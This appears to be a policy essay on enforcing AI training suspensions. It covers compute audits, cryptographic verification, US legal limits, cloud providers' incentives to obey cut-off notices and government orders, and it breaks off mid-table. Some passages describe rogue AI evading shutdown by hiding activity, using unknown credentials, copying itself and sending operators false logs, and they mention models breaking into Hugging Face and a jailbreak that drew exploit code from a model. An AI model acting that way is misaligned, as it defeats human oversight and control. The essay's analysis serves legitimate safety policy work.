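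Lifland wants to slow research on better training methods as well as large training runs. Otherwise, unused improvements would build up during the delay and could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed. To check that this research had slowed, an auditor would have to look at many small experiments instead of one conspicuous run.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies are under pressure to cheat. In a supplement on stronger auditing, they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. That figure is an estimate for a proposed system that no audit of a frontier developer has tested.

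Dean and Larsen also admit that capabilities research is hard to define and has many borderline cases. Executives might deceive the auditor, and staff might conceal work from the executives. They would therefore include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or other documents that carry real penalties for misreporting.

Larsen and Dean published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) on the AI Futures Project's blog. They write that they released the proposal quickly because the matter was urgent, and that they are "not very confident in any given detail". Lifland says he has medium confidence in his own arguments. The log is still the most convincing part of the proposal, because an auditor can't check a company's account of its compute without one.

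### What an unexplained 1% could train

An illustrative account shows how much a small error could hide. Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators for a 720-hour month, or 72 million accelerator-hours. If each performs 4×10^14 operations per second, the total is

72,000,000 × 3,600 × 4×10^14 ≈ 1.04×10^26 operations.

An unexplained 1% of the company's compute is therefore about 10^24 operations, the work of 1,000 accelerators for the whole month. If the 6% error in Dean and Larsen's estimate is a share of all the company's compute, it is about 6×10^24 operations, the work of 6,000 accelerators for the month.

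Epoch AI has estimated the compute used to train several well-known models. The table shows how long the unexplained share would take to perform the same number of operations.

| Model | Estimated training compute | With 1% unexplained | With 6% unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.4×10^24 | 3.3 months | About 16 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2×10^25 | 19 months | 3.2 months |
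| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10^26 | 40 years | 6.7 years |

GPT-6 Astra's run was probably at least as large as Grok 4's. Fithian's low estimate for the length of the run is four months. In that time, 100,000 accelerators would perform about 4×10^26 operations at the speed assumed here, and newer chips would perform more.

An audit with a 6% error could therefore give good assurance that a developer wasn't secretly repeating a run of Astra's size. But it could miss enough compute to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about two weeks. It could also miss many small experiments or a lot of reinforcement learning on an existing model, which might matter more if the suspension was a response to that model's abilities.

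A fixed limit can miss the same problem. Rahman and Tajdari recount that an American executive order, in force from October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A hidden 6% would take 16 months to reach that limit.

The unexplained share could be badly recorded idle time or a mistake in converting between chips, rather than hidden training. In Dean and Larsen's examples, 7% of compute is idle, so an auditor could remove a large source of doubt by measuring the power that supposedly idle machines use. But these percentages cover only declared compute, so they put no upper bound on the work that undeclared machines could do.

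### What a certifier could check in December 2026

Cloud companies already have access logs, billing records and electricity meters, which certifiers could use immediately to confirm that a provider had closed an account and that a named cluster was idle. Recent accelerators also support attestation. Software for detecting training runs works well in tests, but no study has shown that it would work across a whole data centre whose owner was trying to deceive the inspectors. Methods based on power measurements need trials at real sites, and companies would have to build the logs and audits for VCAD.

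Researchers are working on these gaps. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to model weights or data centres. Chip licences could eventually stop unapproved work without anyone having to classify it, but they are years from widespread use.

*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on for permitted work. David says he isn't an expert, but his conclusion follows from the state of the tools. Anyone with a suitable meter can see that a site has shut down, whereas a rival government would need much more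 evidence to believe that a running site was only answering users' questions.

Shutting down whole sites would also stop work that a suspension agreement protects. Companies could avoid this by putting the clusters reserved for the covered work in separate halls, each with its own meter. The certifier would still need to confirm that nobody had moved the covered work to the machines that stayed on. Network records and a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's would be most useful here.

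### Keeping the evidence confidential

The records that would reassure a certifier can contain valuable secrets. A log of code and datasets could reveal how a developer trains its models. Even knowing how many accelerators a run uses and how long it lasts could help a competitor. Saved conversations may contain customers' medical or legal information.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that inspections of AI would cause the same trouble as inspections for nuclear tests, because each gain in assurance may expose more strategic information. In early 1963, according to the article, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could have checked sites when seismologists couldn't tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they might also have spied. The treaty signed later that year left out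 underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Cryptography could reduce how much inspectors have to see. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which the data centre's operator keeps the readable records and gives the verifier only commitments to them. A commitment is a kind of digital fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about a record but lets the verifier detect any later change to it. The verifier chooses some records at random, and the operator enters them into a secure computer that outputs only an agreed result, such as whether the work was permitted.

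The verifier would have to check only a small number of records. If 1% of the records are false and the secure computer can recognise them, checking 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. However, sampling can't detect traffic that was never recorded, so the verifier also needs to know that the records cover all the traffic.

Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply, without revealing the model's weights. If a suspension required a cloud company to replace a new model with an older one, a certifier could use such proofs to check that the company had made the change. The proofs wouldn't show what the company's other machines were doing.

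They also require much more computation than ordinary inference. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the prototype needed about 72 times as much GPU work in tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. If the certifier asked for proof of only one reply in 10,000, chosen at random afterwards, this would add about 0.7% to the GPU work on average. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its formal proofs and the software match in every detail, so someone would have to check that they do before a suspension relied on the system.

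### Constitutional objections in the United States

A developer can consent to monitoring in the suspension agreement. A US law compelling monitoring would face several constitutional objections, and it is uncertain how courts would apply existing cases to AI compute.

The Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches apply to businesses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally needed a warrant if a business refused to let them in. To get one, they didn't need evidence that the business had broken the law. Showing that it had been chosen under a reasonable inspection plan could be enough. A law on AI inspections could include a similar procedure.

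The US Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running car junkyards. Data centres would be hard to add to that list because they have no comparable history of government oversight.

*Patel* also matters for customer records. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court struck down the rule because hotel owners could not have a neutral person review a demand before they obeyed it. A compute provider could make the same objection to a law that gave officials immediate access to its logs. A short review by a judge would probably solve this, but it would add a delay, so the law should let officials order the machines to stop before the review is complete.

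The developer has a weaker claim to Fourth Amendment protection for records that its provider holds. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court decided that a bank customer had no such protection for the bank's records of his account. Billing records for accelerators look similar to those bank records. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court generally required the government to get a warrant for a week or more of phone location records, even though they belonged to the phone company, because they revealed so much about a person's life. A developer could argue that detailed records of its research are closer to location data than to a bill. It would have a stronger claim to protection for its code and its users' conversations than for either the billing or the research records.

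Requiring companies to make public disclosures raises a First Amendment problem because it compels speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that parts of a California law were probably unconstitutional. The law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report accelerator-hours should be easier to defend because the count is more factual. Requiring a company to label its own work "capabilities research" is legally riskier because people disagree about what belongs in that category. Confidential reports to an auditor would probably raise fewer problems than public ones.

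Finally, the government may have to pay for trade secrets it exposes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that it can be a taking requiring compensation if the government reveals them after promising confidentiality. A monitoring law would reduce this risk by limiting who could see the raw records and how they could use them, and by requiring only the information the certifier needed to decide whether the suspended work had stopped.

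## When a provider hesitates

A cloud company that signed the agreement might still be running the developer's machines an hour after receiving a valid notice. Its managers may be waiting for a lawyer or hoping that the certifier will change its mind.

### Why a provider might wait

The most obvious reason for a provider to hesitate is lost revenue. AWS is Anthropic's main training partner, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. It also sells Anthropic's models to other businesses through Bedrock, so it could lose income from both Anthropic and those businesses. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that AWS sold $46 billion of cloud services in the third quarter of 2026, so it could survive the loss. A smaller provider that had borrowed to serve one developer might not survive it.

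Several providers also own part of a developer they might have to cut off. The figures below come from company announcements and press reports.

| Provider | Developer | Investment | Compute contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion by the end of 2024, and up to $25 billion more announced in April 2026 | More than $100 billion over ten years |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, announced in February 2026 | $38 billion over seven years, later increased by $100 billion |
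| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% of the company in October 2025 | $250 billion |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | $30 billion |
| Google | Anthropic | Up to $40 billion, reported in April 2026 | Up to one million TPUs, announced in October 2025 |

Some of this money was conditional, and later funding rounds have changed the size of the stakes. Microsoft's share of OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. If a suspension reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, Microsoft would lose about $6.75 billion on paper, more than 11 times the two weeks' rent in the earlier SpaceX example. But a shareholder could lose far more if the model caused a disaster, so owning shares also gives a provider a reason to enforce the suspension.

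The provider's lawyers will worry about liability for a wrongful suspension, because even a contract that protects the provider can't stop the developer's customers from suing.

Those customers may include hospitals and banks that have nothing to do with the danger. When Google briefly suspended Railway, other companies' websites also went offline for hours.

Managers may also doubt that the trigger has been met, especially if they know that even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. The agreement leaves that judgement to the certifier. However, the developer's chief executive will probably phone the provider at once to say the certifier is wrong, which gives a manager who would rather not act an excuse to wait for more evidence.

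No cloud provider wants to be the first to cut off a developer, because the developer may move its business for good to a rival that keeps serving it.

### What it would take to make a provider act

A provider that cared only about money would carry out the suspension if

R + S + H + qL < dP.

The left side is the expected cost of acting. R is the revenue the provider loses, including future business that goes to rivals; S is the loss on its shares in the developer; and H is the cost of harm to other users. L is what the provider would pay for a wrongful suspension, and q is the chance of having to pay it. The right side is the expected penalty for not acting. P is the penalty, including damage to the provider's reputation, and d is the chance that someone detects and proves the failure to act.

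Suppose a two-week suspension costs the provider $580 million in rent, $200 million on its shares and $50 million through harm to others. The provider also faces a 20% chance of paying $1 billion for a wrongful suspension, which adds an expected $200 million. Ignoring the notice carries an 80% chance of a $500 million penalty.

| Terms of the agreement | Expected cost of acting | Expected penalty for not acting | Does the provider act? |
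| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | $1,030 million | $400 million | No |
| Developer pays during the suspension | $450 million | $400 million | No |
| Liability protection | $830 million | $400 million | No |
| Both payment and liability protection | $250 million | $400 million | Yes |
| No protection, but a $1.5 billion penalty | $1,030 million | $1,200 million | Yes |

The penalty would have to exceed about $1.3 billion without protection, but about $310 million is enough with payment and liability protection together. The small fines in California's vetoed SB 1047 would not have changed any of these results.

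A fixed penalty also gives a provider that has already missed the deadline no reason to hurry. Each extra day of service earns it about $42 million in rent. With an 80% chance of detection, the penalty would have to grow by more than $52 million a day to make waiting unprofitable. If the developer pays whether or not the machines run, the provider earns no extra rent by waiting.

Some managers would stop a dangerous model at a loss. Others would hesitate even when stopping it was cheaper, because their boss could easily blame them for the outage, while many people would share responsibility for a disaster.

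### When four providers must all act

Suppose that four providers must act for the suspension to be complete, and that each does so independently with probability 95%. The chance that all four act is

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%.

Exactly one provider fails to act about 17% of the time, and two or more fail about 1.4% of the time. To make a complete suspension 95% likely, each provider would have to be about 98.7% reliable.

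Providers would watch one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. If all four always did the same thing, the suspension would be complete 95% of the time, but nobody would act the other 5%. If they decided independently, all four would fail to act only about six times in a million.

The certifier could encourage providers to follow each other's example by telling each one as soon as another confirms that it has stopped the work. But a contract shouldn't let a provider wait for another's confirmation, because if all four contracts did, no provider would have to stop first.

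### Amazon and Parler

Cloud companies have sometimes cut off customers on their own judgement. In January 2021 Amazon Web Services (AWS) stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Before that, AWS had told Parler several times that its users' posts broke the rules, according to *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Parler didn't deny it and said it was working on the problem, and AWS had continued to host the site.

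On 6 January a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. Amazon banned Parler from its hosting service, AWS, on 9 January, citing a "steady increase" in violent content, as TheBlaze reported, and the site went offline late the next day. AWS promised to preserve Parler's data so that the company could move it.

Parler sued for breach of contract and antitrust violations, claiming that Amazon wanted to favour Twitter. On 21 January a federal judge, Barbara Rothstein, refused to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued. Paul Alan Levy wrote that day that she agreed the contract allowed suspension, and even termination without notice. By then Parler had only a bare-bones site that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021). Parler returned with a new host in mid-February, about five weeks after the cut-off.

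The ruling should reassure a provider that fears a court will immediately undo a suspension. But Parler hadn't denied breaking the rules, whereas an AI developer would probably dispute the evidence and could also accuse the provider of favouring a rival. Amazon, for example, has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The timing is less encouraging, because AWS already knew about the violations and it seems to have taken a riot and a public outcry to make it act. A suspension agreement is supposed to work before anything like that happens.

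### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft acted more slowly and more narrowly in 2025. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls recorded through mass surveillance. Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 August that an outside law firm would review the allegations, and noted that its standard terms prohibit this use.

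On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft's president told staff that the company had disabled a set of services to the unit (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The cut-off covered certain cloud storage and AI services but didn't affect the cybersecurity services Microsoft provides to Israel, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025).

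The review used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and emails, and Microsoft said it never accessed the ministry's content (Jewish News, *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*). The review still found evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. A provider can therefore learn a good deal about a customer without reading the customer's data.

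But Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the country before Microsoft acted, within days of the article, according to a Guardian report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reports that the store held up to 8,000 terabytes. The checkpoint in the earlier illustration was 14 terabytes, less than 1/500 of that size.

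A senior Israeli defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the cut-off was not harming military operations. The source had an obvious reason to say so, but the claim is plausible if the unit had already moved its data. A provider that wants seven weeks to investigate an AI developer should first block the developer from exporting its checkpoints.

### Should shutdown be a last resort?

Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, argued in a blog post on 23 November 2026 that kill switches are the wrong focus for AI safety. He compared them to a car's emergency brake, which is "there as a last resort" while the ordinary brakes and steering keep the driver safe (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches*). Garman wants developers to test their controls under stress and monitor their models continuously. He thinks an AI agent should have no more permissions than the person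 using it.

He has a commercial interest in this argument, since AWS sells tools for controlling agents as well as access to the models. He also urged companies to deploy AI boldly (Moore, 2026, *Get the foundation right*). But he is right that limiting an agent's permissions can prevent many emergencies at a much lower cost than a shutdown.

Permissions are less useful when the danger is the model itself. If a test shows that a half-trained model can break into well-defended computers, limiting what its future users can do won't restrict a thief who steals the weights. Carmakers still fit emergency brakes and check that they work. According to Bensinger, Garman himself accepted that responsible development might include halting production of new models, even if competitors kept releasing theirs.

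The parties can make suspension a last resort by setting a high threshold for triggering it. If the provider also treats suspension as a last resort after the notice arrives, it will look for milder measures while the work continues.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warn in *AI Kill Switches* that a broader shutdown may cause more disruption, since disconnecting a data centre is very different from disconnecting one chip. Before ordering a shutdown, officials may have to find out where the incident is coming from and which measure would stop it with the least disruption. They may also need to know who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it has worked.

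A suspension agreement can settle most of these questions beforehand by naming the machines, the contacts and the evidence the provider must supply. But the parties can't predict where an incident will start. If an agent has escaped to machines outside the agreement, officials may need several broad shutdowns at once, with the disruption CSET warns about.

### If the provider still doesn't act

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, describes six increasingly drastic steps US authorities could take against an AI system that had escaped its operator's control.

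| Step | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
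| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre operators | Officials miss a connection, or their legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the facility's grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI reaches machines abroad |

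Colgan and colleagues point out that the early steps can all fail together. The developer may be unwilling or unable to act, an attacker or the AI may have compromised the controls, or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control. A capable AI could cause several of these failures by deceiving its operators or sending them false logs. A suspension agreement deals with unwillingness and disagreement, but would do little about false logs if the certifier also relied on them.

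If private firms don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. A judge could order the data centre's operator to stop the machines, but getting that order takes time. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that a rogue agent might use the delay to copy itself elsewhere. An ordinary training run wouldn't do that, but it might finish before the judge ruled.

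Cutting grid power is a weak backstop. Federal and state officials have no quick, lawful way to do it because grid rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in such an emergency. Even if officials could disconnect a data centre, it might keep running on backup power, as data centres did in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so a dangerous model could be running at any of many smaller, less visible sites. Cutting the power would also stop the work of everyone else in the building.

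Vermeer was right that someone can shut down a machine by unplugging a cable, but it is hard to get a person with the authority and willingness to do so to the right cable in time. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to carry out the decision.

### Drills, deadlines and a second party

Drills can show whether a provider is able to stop the work. If a developer's compute costs $1.25 billion a month, stopping all of its machines for ten minutes would waste about $290,000, plus the cost of restarting. That is a small price for finding out that a phone number is wrong or that a job restarts by itself. An outsider should watch, because a provider that tests its own controls may be too easily satisfied.

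Drills can't quickly prove that a provider is reliable. A provider would have to pass 59 drills in a row to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 95% of the time. With monthly drills, that would take almost five years. Drills also reveal little about whether a provider would be willing to carry out a real suspension, since stopping for ten minutes doesn't risk losing a valuable customer.

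A deadline makes hesitation visible, because without one a provider can claim for days that it is still considering the notice. But a deadline is only useful if the alarm comes early enough. OpenAI gives its own staff a 30-minute deadline and says its current monitoring would have alerted them more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), though that claim relies on hindsight. The agreement also has to specify what happens when the provider misses the deadline.

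If a provider hesitates, it is best for a second party to be able to stop the machines. The provider could set up a credential that ends jobs on the named clusters but can't start new ones or read any data. An independent custodian would hold the credential and could use it only after the provider had received a valid notice and missed the deadline. Using it could require the consent of several people, to reduce the risk of theft or sabotage.

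If this backup worked in 80% of the cases where a provider failed to act, each provider's machines would stop 99% of the time. The chance of a complete suspension with four providers would rise from 81% to about 96%. This assumes that the providers fail independently. The 80% would be too optimistic if the credential relied on the same control software that the provider's staff use, because one fault could then disable both the credential and the staff's controls.

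A second party also gives the provider less reason to hesitate. In the earlier example, a provider could earn about $580 million in rent over two weeks by ignoring the notice. If the custodian would stop the machines an hour after the deadline, the provider would earn only about $1.7 million by ignoring the notice.

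## When a government compels or forbids a cut-off

A provider ready to honour a suspension agreement may still receive a government order that contradicts it. The order could take three forms.

| Order | Example | Promise the provider would break by obeying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend although the agreed condition isn't met | An official demands that the machines stop, but the certifier has sent no notice | Its promise to serve the developer |
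| Keep running although the condition is met | A government wants the model for its armed forces and forbids the cut-off | Its promise to the certifier |
| Suspend more or less than agreed | The agreement covers one cluster, but the order covers the whole account, or exempts half the cluster | One promise or the other, depending on the difference |

### Orders, contracts and foreign law

A valid order from the provider's own government usually prevails over a contract. American courts generally excuse a company for breaking a contract when such an order prevents it from performing, unless the company accepted that risk. The Defense Production Act also protects companies from damages for complying with orders issued under it. A developer could therefore lose its compute without compensation, or a provider could be forbidden to act on a certifier's valid notice.

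A government order excuses a provider from liability only for what the order requires. If the order covers one cluster and the provider closes the whole account, it may be liable for closing the rest. A provider that acts on an official's phone call may have no excuse. A suspension agreement should therefore require the provider to ask for a written order that names its legal authority, and to send copies to the developer and the certifier if the law allows.

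Orders from two countries are harder to reconcile. In January 1986 President Reagan froze Libyan assets, including deposits at American banks' foreign branches. A Libyan bank sued Bankers Trust, an American bank, for about $131 million it held in a London account there. In *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust* (1987), an English court ordered Bankers Trust to pay, because English law governed the account and allowed payment in London.

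The European Union also forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran. After Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with Iran's Bank Melli, the EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that Telekom might have to prove that the sanctions were not the reason. But the court told German judges to consider whether forcing Telekom to continue the contracts would cost it too much.

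Neither ruling shows how a provider can obey both governments. In practice, the government that can punish the people who operate the controls has the advantage. An American company may be able to switch off machines in Ireland from an office in Virginia, so the location of the controls matters as much as the location of the chips.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US government's order on two of Anthropic's models is closest to the first form, although Anthropic had no known suspension agreement. The order restricted access to finished models, but Anthropic kept its accelerators.

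Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

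Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it during a call with White House officials on 11 June, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

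Amazon's role is hard to interpret. It had a stake in Anthropic and earned income from selling its models, so it had reasons to keep quiet. That makes its warning more credible, but Amazon also had a stake in OpenAI. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, and Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether he expected the government to restrict Anthropic's models.

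Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without further details. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

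The 90-minute ultimatum came before the formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### Why every customer lost access

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models to any country or providing them to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not US citizens or lawful permanent residents. The letter did not order Anthropic to switch the models off. The requirement applied "until further notice", and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

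Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. If 80 million foreign users had been on Fable 5, a nationality check that was right 99% of the time would still have let through 800,000 of them, with a possible penalty for each. Businesses had also built the models into their own software, so a foreign contractor might use one without logging in to Anthropic's service. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to check for such hidden connections.

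The cloud platforms followed Anthropic. At 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, AWS wrote in a notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. AWS left Anthropic's other models running. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry had also offered Fable 5, and Anthropic later promised to restore it there. No cloud company is known to have resisted. They had little reason to, because Anthropic itself had made the request and was unlikely to sue them or take its business elsewhere for complying.

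### The legal basis

Reports disagree about which law the government used. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Cites 10 USC 3252 to Fight Export Directive* connects the dispute to a statute on supply-chain risks in military procurement. That statute belongs to Anthropic's separate quarrel with the Pentagon. Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cites two others:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
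- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both provisions concern exports, and it is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer but never gets the model's weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give the department the power to control remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have it.

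The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations don't treat sharing finished software as a "deemed export" (a release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States), even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also points out that the military-intelligence rule names particular countries, while the order covered the whole world.

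Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The wording of the cited laws makes the criticisms more persuasive, but no court is known to have decided the question.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government over the order on 23 June. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

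### How the models came back

The models returned in stages. The letter of 26 June allowed only Mythos 5 to return, and only for named organisations. Some coverage gives the impression that both models were back by then. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), for example, described Anthropic's "most powerful models" as back online on a limited basis.

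| Date | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 26 June | The government allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5, 19 days after the cut-off |

Fable 5 was also working on Amazon's Bedrock service on 1 July, as a developer confirmed in Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

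Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Nobody had published these conditions beforehand. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties had asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the restriction and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

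The cut-off probably did not prevent much harm. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and each could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the security expert Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. Sacks had said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge his claim.

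A suspension agreement would have required a certifier to examine Amazon's report before anyone lost access. The examination might have taken a few days, and the model would have stayed online during that time unless the agreement allowed a short hold after a first alarm.

### The Pentagon and the cloud companies

Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply the models on the Pentagon's terms. Using the Act this way would have resembled an order to keep running, because it would have overridden the developer's own limits.

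The government chose a different punishment. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could no longer do any commercial business with Anthropic. Read literally, the announcement would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to either give up their military contracts or stop renting accelerators to Anthropic and selling its models.

The formal designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" in March was much narrower. It barred the military from using Anthropic's models and barred contractors from using them in work for the Pentagon, as Herrera and Nolan explain. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all said they would keep offering the models for other work, and none is known to have withdrawn Anthropic's compute. They waited for the formal order and applied it as written, as a suspension agreement should require.

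Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final, and Anthropic was still contesting its blacklisting in mid-June.

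### Services lost under sanctions

Companies have lost essential digital services because of government pressure. These cases involved ordinary software, but the suppliers faced the same choice that a compute provider would face.

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch subsidiary of Russia's Alfa-Bank. The United States imposed sanctions on both on 6 April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Dutch bank reportedly had enough money, but it couldn't operate without suppliers that included Microsoft. A court declared it bankrupt on 22 April, even though a US licence had allowed companies until 6 May to wind down their dealings with Alfa-Bank and its subsidiaries. The bankruptcy trustees then had to go to court to get access to the bank's data.

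In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the "sanctioned official". The report and the reply can both be true, since Khan could lose his account while the court kept the others. But Microsoft did not make clear who decided to disconnect him.

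The EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Microsoft blocked Nayara's email and other services on 22 July. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the block, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court ruled.

| Case | Whose order | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank | United States | Bankrupt after 16 days |
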